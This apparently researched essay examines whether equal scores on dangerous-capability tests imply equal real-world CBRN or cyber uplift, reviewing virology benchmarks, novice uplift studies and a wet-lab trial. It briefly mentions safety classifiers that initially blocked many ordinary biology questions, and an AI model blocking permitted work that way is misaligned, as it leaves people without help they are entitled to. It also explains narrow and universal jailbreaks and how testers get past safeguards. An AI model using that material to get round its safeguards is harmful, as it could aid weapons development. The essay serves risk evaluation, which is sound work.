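# Does equal performance on a dangerous-capability demonstration mean equal real-world uplift?

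## What a demonstration shows and what uplift means

Before releasing a new AI model, large developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm. Most of this testing concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons expose people to radiation or contaminate a place with it, without a nuclear explosion. The public evidence on AI and CBRN weapons is mostly about biology, but decisions in 2026 about who may use the strongest models depended mainly on cyber capability.

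A demonstration is a recorded case of a model doing all or part of a dangerous task, either in a test or in a red-team exercise, where testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. For instance, a model might correct a faulty laboratory procedure or find a software flaw that an intruder could use. Developers and governments use demonstrations to compare models. If model A has done a task, and model B, which is already on the market, does it too, many people conclude that A adds no more real-world danger than B. Versions of this inference appear in the release decisions of 2025 and 2026, including the argument over the US order that withdrew Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

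A match refutes the claim that only A can do the task, so any case against A that rested on that claim needs another basis. But it proves only that something can happen at least once. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) accept that red-teaming can provide such "existence proofs" but deny that it can show, on its own, whether a model systematically helps non-experts more than public tools do. Showing that requires measuring a different quantity.

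### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more likely a given person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have:

uplift = P(success with the model and existing tools) − P(success with existing tools)

The baseline is the existing tools, which may include internet search, textbooks, older AI models and rival models. Both probabilities depend on the person and the task, so no model has a single uplift. In an invented example, a novice whose chance of success rises from 1% with a search engine to 10% with the model has an uplift of 9 percentage points, and a trained biologist whose chance rises from 60% to 75% has an uplift of 15 points.

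Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio of a person's performance with AI to their performance alone. On that measure the novice gains tenfold and the biologist only 1.25-fold, so the ranking is reversed. The ratio allows comparison between tasks with different scoring scales. When the unaided person could never succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But the flag is the same whether the person now succeeds three times in 1,000 or every time. For judging how much danger a model adds, the difference in success rates seems the better guide, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes.

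Uplift differs between novices and experts, with some factors favoring one group and some the other. A novice starts near zero and has more room to gain, but may not know what to ask for and often cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one. An expert already knows much of what the model would supply and so has less to gain, but asks sharper questions, catches mistakes and has the practical skill to act on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly puts a weapon within reach of unskilled ones.

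Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the change in performance from one model version to the next. A claim that a new model gives "no uplift" can therefore be about people's performance or the model's, and only people's performance is relevant to danger.

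The baseline for measuring uplift is also changing. Uplift studies usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that participants in the comparison group can use a commercial chatbot after hours. A study may therefore find a small difference partly because both groups used AI.

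Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what the baseline already allows. Once B is on the market it belongs to the baseline, and the relevant success term for A becomes:

P(success with A, B and other tools) − P(success with B and other tools)

Anyone who infers equal danger from a matched demonstration assumes that this difference is close to zero. That assumption is stronger than it looks, because even if A and B have exactly the same uplift over a search engine, they may fail at different points, and a person with both can use one where the other fails. The choice of baseline also matters over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small marginal increases can add up to a large one.

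Operational risk, which is broader than either term, is the chance and scale of real harm, given who has access to the model, what safeguards apply and which steps of an attack happen outside the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks this risk into the number of people who might attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from each successful attack. Uplift mainly raises the chance of success, though cheap and competent help may also lead more people to try.

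The other factors can matter most. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year and that biological attacks remain extremely rare, so skill has not been the only thing holding people back. It gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have, because the cult had made the chemical but had not worked out how to release it effectively. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well; most evaluations test laboratory work.

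### Expert answers without uplift

Gupta and colleagues ran one of the largest controlled studies of how much demonstrated skill and uplift differ. They recruited 527 non-experts across the four CBRN fields. No participant could have completed a degree in the subject, and all except those in the nuclear field needed at least one relevant college course. Each wrote a plan for a fixed attack scenario. Some had only a search engine, some had a pre-release frontier model from the start, and some planned without the model on one day and revised with it on another. Subject experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

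A gain counted as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans that they revised with it. The experts separately judged the model's instruction against the standard of someone with a doctorate who is used to teaching beginners. It met or exceeded that standard in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological cases, 26% of nuclear cases and 19% of biological cases, but material uplift appeared only in the radiological field.

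The model did equally well in the chemical and radiological fields on expert-quality instruction, the measure that most resembles a demonstration, but it materially improved people's plans in only one of them. There is little reason to expect equal performance to mean equal uplift for two models when it did not for a single model in two fields.

The null results call for caution. Nobody carried out any plan, so the grades are expert guesses about feasibility. Amazon was also testing its own model. The decision rule was demanding because it included a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for significance when a study makes many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that such corrections can hide real risks in this field. Revised chemical plans did improve operationally, but by less than the rule required, so the finding of "no material uplift" still allows for some improvement.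 Amazon later retrained the model and updated its content filters, and on retesting found it below the thresholds in every field.

### How a match can mislead about capability

A test is saturated when most models pass it, so it can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Many CBRN tests are becoming saturated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the best models approaching or passing expert scores on a range of biological and chemical benchmarks, and Gupta and colleagues call expert-level instruction a baseline capability, "not a differentiator". Two models that both score 98% on an easy test may differ greatly in how well they handle the hard parts of a real project.

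Testers can also pick a success from many attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in five therefore has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The tester can pick out a successful run because they know the right answer, but a user who lacks the answer cannot.

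Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. If B's testers worked for a month and A's for an afternoon, equal scores suggest that A is the stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites outside groups that reportedly added their own software around a model and drew out more cyber capability than tests before release had measured. Scores can also be too high, because a model that was trained on the test questions will look better than it is. Equal scores may therefore overstate B's capability, understate A's, or both.

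A demonstration may use a narrow task to represent a broad skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a score captures that skill rather than only a part that is easy to mark. The problem is acute for weapons because researchers cannot legally or ethically test the real task, so they use harmless stand-ins, such as growing a low-risk bacterium. Vaccaro and colleagues propose admitting a stand-in only if it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation. That is a sensible minimum, but a stand-in that just meets it leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, so two models could easily tie on the stand-in and differ on the real task.

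The gap between a demonstration and real-world uplift is often a gap between knowledge and manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes uplift seen in people's answers from "real uplift", seen when people with no laboratory experience work at a bench. Its pilot was too small to yield a statistically significant result, and a larger randomised wet-lab trial followed in 2026.

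The most consequential substitution, probably, is one step for a long project. Its effect is easy to underestimate without doing the sums.

### A twenty-step example

Suppose that model A succeeds at each step of a project 95% of the time and model B 75% of the time. A tester gives each model ten attempts at one step. B fails all ten about once in a million trials, and A practically never does, so both models pass and the demonstration shows no difference between them.

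Now suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which must succeed, and the outcomes are independent. With one attempt at each step, A has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing the project and B has a 0.3% chance (0.75^20). A is only 20 percentage points more likely than B to succeed at a single step, but more than 100 times as likely to finish the project.

If the user gets three attempts at each step and always notices when one fails, A's chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.05^3, and it completes all 20 steps 99.75% of the time. B's chance per step rises to 1 − 0.25^3, or 98.4%, and it finishes 73% of the time. If the user had ten attempts at each step, as the tester did, both models would finish almost every time.

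Real users will notice some errors and miss others. In the table, the limit is still three attempts per step, but the share of errors the user catches varies, and any missed error ruins the project.

| Share of errors the user notices | A finishes | B finishes | A's chance divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.3% | 113 |
| Half | 59% | 4% | 13 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 41% | 2.2 |
| All | 99.75% | 73% | 1.4 |

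If the user would have had almost no chance of finishing without a model, these percentages are also the uplifts. Inferring equal uplift from equal demonstrations is badly wrong when users cannot spot errors and nearly right when they can, but even a user who catches nine errors in ten is more than twice as likely to finish with A.

An expert may do almost as well with B as with A, in which case the matched demonstration is a fair guide. A novice finishes more than a third of the time with A but almost never with B. Developers' CBRN tests focus largely on novices, the group for whom a matched demonstration is least informative.

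It also suggests that the inference from equal performance to equal uplift should be more reliable in cyber than in biology. An attempt to exploit a software flaw on one's own machine usually works or fails within moments, and the user can see which. A mistake in a culture may stay hidden for days or weeks. However, a failed cyberattack on a live target can alert its defenders and rule out a second try.

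The assumption that steps are independent has some support from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he took results on software and research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR and found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted them about as well as METR's more complex curve. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from their own mistakes.

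Models can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete reliably. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Models can now complete far longer tasks, but occasional success is still different from reliable success.

Later work has cast doubt on the constant failure rate itself. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents in production decision-making, reports that it accelerates instead. Zhao shows why plotting success against task length cannot settle the dispute. If some tasks are inherently harder than others, those that survive to long durations will mostly be the easy ones,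 so the failure rate will seem to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task.

The result of the twenty-step example depends heavily on how much tasks differ. If B's 75% comes from handling every step of three projects in four and no step of the fourth, it would finish 75% of projects at the first attempt, whoever was using it, and extra attempts would not help. This version and the one with independent steps have the same single-step score but differ in how often two runs of the same task agree, which is the information Zhao uses. In METR's earlier data, under assumptions that Zhao admits the data cannot verify, repeated runs of five frontier models are evidence against a steady or falling average failure rate. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. The 36% and 0.3% therefore illustrate what equal demonstration results can conceal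 and are not a forecast for any pair of models. Testers could narrow the uncertainty cheaply by running each model many times on the same tasks and publishing every outcome instead of the best of ten.

### Equal capability, unequal access

Two models with the same abilities can add different amounts of risk because their safeguards differ. These safeguards include training to refuse, monitoring, limits on access, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers, and to a small set of partners as Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards. Open-weight models have the weakest protection because anyone can download their parameters, alter them and run the result privately. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer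 can't recall the model.

The weaker model can be cheaper to use. In the twenty-step example, a user who catches every error needs about 1.3 attempts per step with B and 1.05 with A. If an attempt with B costs half as much, finishing a project costs less with B, even when the cost of failed projects is included. A demonstration that reports only success or failure does not show this difference in cost.

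The number of users then multiplies any uplift. In another invented example, a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of success in 10,000 attempted break-ins produces 100 extra successes, while a model that adds 30 points in only 50 attempts produces 15. Testing the model alone would not reveal either total.

### Three questions that need separate answers

People arguing over matched demonstrations tend to treat three questions as one. Suppose testers get past A's safeguards and obtain an explanation of a software flaw, and B gives the same explanation to anyone who asks.

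*What does the demonstrated output add?* In this case it adds almost nothing, because a person who wants the explanation can get it from B, or perhaps from a search engine. Equal performance is more informative about this question than about the others, provided that B's output is as complete and reliable as A's and that the testers didn't have to know the answer to get it.

If the question is what the whole model could add if its safeguards failed, the explanation matters mainly as a sign of how the testers obtained it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. If the testers found only a narrow jailbreak, the harmless explanation may be all that a user could get from it. A universal jailbreak would give its user A's full reliability on every step of a long project, so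 B's ability to match A on one of those steps would be little reassurance.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a method that estimates these quantities separately. The developer estimates the existing risk without the model, then the risk if the model were available without safeguards, and then how much the safeguards reduce that risk, based on how much time and effort testers needed to get around them. The added risk is the risk with safeguards minus the existing risk. A matched demonstration gives a small piece of evidence about the risk without safeguards and no evidence about how strong the safeguards are.

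*Do the two models deserve the same treatment?* This is a policy decision that depends on all the factors in operational risk, each model's benefits to honest users, and the options still available. If B is an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, whereas the developer of A can still add a classifier or limit access. A government that restricts A but not an equally dangerous B should explain why. But being no more dangerous than B is a reason to release A only if B was safe enough to release, and a match on a dangerous task may be the first evidence that it was not.

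## Virology tests and the wet-lab trial

Inferring danger from a model's test score assumes that the score predicts what a person using the model can do. The best public evidence on that assumption comes from virology. Researchers have tested models on hard laboratory questions, tested novices on such questions with and without a model's help, and watched novices attempt the lab work. Models outscored experts on the questions and helped novices answer far more of them correctly, but the models of mid-2025 made little measurable difference to how novices did in the lab.

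### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical work with viruses. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop it. Many earlier tests resembled university exams. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that such exams miss troubleshooting, a major part of successful laboratory work that involves finding out why an experiment failed and what to change.

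The questions often include an image, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task rather than reading about it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that the writers wanted practically relevant questions that nobody could find on the internet. The test covers work such as isolating viruses, altering them genetically and growing cells. It leaves out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous, so even this test is an indirect measure of dangerous capability. It measures help with methods that a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker would both need.

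Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). There is no partial credit, so an expert who judges six out of seven statements correctly scores zero on that question. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

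Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% when the test came out and, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields.

Scores have risen since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every expert who had taken the VCT. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored every expert. The test is therefore saturated as a comparison with people, although raw scores still differ between models.

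*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a spring 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, gives a higher range of 55% to 61% for the latest models and compares that to the performance of teams of top virologists. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. One possible reason is that SecureBio scores models both on the full test and on a subset without images. Prompting may also have differed. Comparisons are therefore safest when one team has run both models in the same way. SecureBio now does this for models from nine companies and publishes the results on a dashboard.

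Refusals complicate the comparison further. On a companion test about especially worrying human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. If testers mark refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 looks very weak. If they drop refusals, they judge it on fewer than 10% of the questions, which may be easier than the rest. Two models can therefore tie under one scoring rule and differ widely under the other. Whether a model refused or didn't know the answer matters for risk, because someone may be able to get around a refusal but not a lack of knowledge.

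### Novices answering with and without models

An expert's question gives a model a clear description of the problem, which a novice may be unable to provide. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the models' ability remains when novices use them. Their team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data, and from SecureBio. They recruited 57 biology novices and used eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico").

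The study had two parts. In the first, ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, including those from the VCT, alternating between AI models and only the internet. In the second, another 47 people with scientific or technical training and some programming experience did long coding and design tasks, either with or without models. Most of them did just one task, and the longest task allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI access could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. People without it used ordinary web search with the AI summaries switched off.

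Zhang and colleagues report that access to models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Their accuracy figures, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, fit that reading. The share of right answers was therefore about three and a half times as high with models, a gain of about 12 percentage points. That is still a large effect, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

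On the VCT itself, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone, which is within the range that random guessing could produce, and 27.7% with models, which is above the experts' 22.2%. The comparison with experts has attracted much of the attention, but the study's design doesn't fully support the claim that novices with AI outperform virologists. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30. It also rests on 60 of the VCT's questions and on the same ten people, and some of the study's participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts for them. The finding that models help still holds, since the same novices did far worse without them.

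On one task, a long exercise in virus design, models gave no benefit. Participants with models scored 53.4%, while those with only the internet scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on. They suspect this removed most of the models' advantage, since much of what models offer is help finding and digesting the literature. The result is weak evidence, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused. Still, it is consistent with the point that uplift depends on what other resources a person has.

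Novices with models often did worse than the models alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

The two columns are only loosely related, so a model's score doesn't determine its user's score. The molecular biology test has the second-highest score for models alone and the lowest for novices using them. On Humanity's Last Exam, people working with models beat the best model by itself, perhaps because they could try several models and compare the answers.

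Part of the loss came from people not trusting good advice. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but 83% tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They were not good at telling which answers were right. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models. An unnoticed error affects only one question in a test, but it can ruin a long project, as in the twenty-step example.

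Nine in ten participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hinder such use. That seems too strong, because participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The VCT's questions also avoid overtly hazardous material, so they may have triggered few refusals.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Running a successful experiment takes much more than answering a question about a failed one. The few earlier studies were small or short. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the first large randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind today's chatbots.) Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body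 of AI developers, was one of the funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

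Participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The other two were a preliminary exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later one in measuring RNA.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main measure of success in advance.

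People in the model group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group, but four people in that group later reported occasionally using AI for study. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On this measure, which the team had chosen beforehand, the models gave no detectable uplift.

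The other results mildly favour the model group. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent, since someone who never starts a task fails all of its steps. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

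### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks, with one fewer in the model group than in the other group. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate that the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In absolute terms, the range runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven.

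Suppose models double a novice's chance of finishing, from 4% to 8%. In a trial of this size, about three people in the internet group and six in the model group should finish. But with numbers this small, more people would finish in the internet group than in the model group in about one trial in ten.

The trial had less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. The team calculates that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

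The team also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values and a probability for each. The model uses the results of each task to improve the estimates for the others, while allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. The team estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence, as the two intervals measure different things.) The team chose this analysis after learning how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than a result planned in advance. It is probably still the best single number available, because it uses information that the count of nine leaves out.

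The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect" but also points to signs of modest help. A 1.4-fold or even twofold increase remains quite possible.

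Whether that is reassuring depends on the starting point, because doubling a 6.6% chance adds far more successes than doubling a chance of one in 1,000. The participants also had a laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine their separate tasks into one continuous process. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who must arrange the laboratory, materials and whole process alone.

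### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Models that beat virologists on troubleshooting questions may have helped so little at the bench in part because laboratory work depends on manual skill and visual judgment. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how to handle a sample without contaminating it. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Those who used the models more did not clearly do better. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

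But when participants had to choose fragments and chemicals for DNA assembly, the models frequently suggested the wrong ones. The model group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

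In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study of the participants' conversations with the models. They conclude that incorrect advice was common and that a lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method with a 2026 model that recommended the correct ones. SecureBio makes the test whose relevance is in dispute, so it would be good for people with no stake in the test to read the transcripts too. The finding does agree with what Hong and colleagues had reported.

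If the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill, better models would change little until people found better ways to learn physical skills from them. But if it was bad advice, every improvement in accuracy should bring novices closer to success, and the null result will soon be out of date. The trial cannot show which obstacle mattered more, but the DNA task suggests that bad advice was at least a substantial part of the problem, because choosing fragments from a list needs no manual skill.

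This makes the VCT scores less puzzling. o3 outscored 94% of virologists but still got more than half of the questions wrong. A model's rank among experts doesn't show that error rate, which matters most to novices.

### Newer models and the UK's findings

Most of the trial took place before participants could use GPT-5, which became available to them on 7 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 was available only in the final week. By the time the results came out six months later, developers had released four more frontier models with better biological abilities. Torres said that these seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, a fault that had held participants back. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. People have also had another year of practice with chatbots, and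 developers increasingly connect models to specialised biology software.

Safeguards, however, may leave someone using a 2026 model through a normal account with less help than the model could give. The trial's participants used models without safety classifiers, whereas the public version of Fable 5 launched with classifiers that initially blocked many ordinary biology questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and that warning applies even more to later models.

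The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported stronger effects in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with access to models were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus than those with only the internet, and AISI tested this in a real laboratory. AISI's internal studies also found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that models were much more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

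These results are compatible with the Hong trial. Writing a protocol that could work is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured, and they also found a several-fold gain. Following a protocol through weeks of bench work is a different task. A fivefold increase is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. The novices' success is a demonstration rather than a measure of uplift, since five people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks without a model.

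As of October 2026, no randomised wet-lab trial using 2026 models seems to have been published, though Active Site planned to complete a follow-up during the year. Until such a trial is published, claims about whether the newest models help novices with lab work are extrapolations from test scores, written plans and a trial of earlier models.

### Early warning or false alarm

One argument for relying on tests like the VCT is that they are fast. A developer can run one before releasing a model, while the Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish. If governments waited for a laboratory result on every model, they would always be regulating older models. The VCT showed in early 2025 that models could give troubleshooting advice at an expert level. Later evidence has so far been consistent with what the test suggested, with AI helping novices answer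 such questions, write workable protocols and perhaps get further in the laboratory.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on novices' lack of those skills for protection. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher. The designers had expected that task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that it would be wrong to dismiss the fact that any novices managed to produce a virus. But five of the nine who did so had no help from AI, so the result is more a reason to worry about the baseline risk than to think that models raise the risk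 far above it.

One especially good piece of evidence that tests overstate risk comes from a study that accompanied the trial. Experts and people with strong forecasting records publicly predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the predictions were less than twice the actual rate for the internet group but about five times the actual rate for the model group. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and it had no visible effect. They may have had reasons besides test scores for expecting this, and luck played some part because so few people completed the tasks.

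Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories from people in Cold War weapons programmes, argues that a model's help might keep failing because a person who needs it will not know when the advice is bad. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues measured supports this. But her argument weakens as models improve, because a user who cannot detect errors can still do well if the model makes very few.

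A high VCT score seems like a good reason to add safeguards and run a laboratory trial, but a poor measure of how much danger a model adds. A low score is more informative, because a model that cannot answer expert questions about failed experiments is unlikely to help a novice fix one. This holds only if testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance and have not mistaken refusals for ignorance.

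Neither human study, though, compared one model with another. Participants in both could choose among several models, and each study measured the difference between having AI and not having it. The studies show that a model's score is only loosely related to its user's performance, which is a reason to doubt that two models with the same score must give the same uplift. They do not show how much the uplift from two such models would differ.

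Comparing two models directly would be expensive. If about 6% of novices finish the core tasks with one model and 12% with the other, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and each person would need weeks of laboratory time. A smaller trial would yield more information if it counted the steps people complete, as Hong and colleagues recommend, because nearly every participant would then contribute some data. Giving each group a single model would add little expense. Experts need to be studied too. Developers' own trials have included PhD-level biologists, but mostly to write plans. Even the best trials would use harmless stand-ins, because making the components of a real weapon would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

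## Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological risk ratings

Anthropic and OpenAI run the biological and chemical weapons tests they have on a new model, compare the results with those of earlier models, and put the new model in a risk category that determines its safeguards. They rely on these tests because developers cannot run a laboratory trial with hundreds of novices before every release. The ratings are useful for deciding how cautious to be, but models with the same rating can differ greatly in the uplift they give.

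### The Opus 4 planning trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy set out its rules for managing severe risks. It required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them.

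Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023, according to the two models' system card, a report on their tests and safeguards. With a fixed baseline, a rival's new release can't make the next Claude model look safer, and small increases from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed. But the result doesn't measure marginal risk, because people had better tools by 2025.

Anthropic's closest evidence to a measurement of uplift came from a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet for comparison because it considered the internet the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's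 *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

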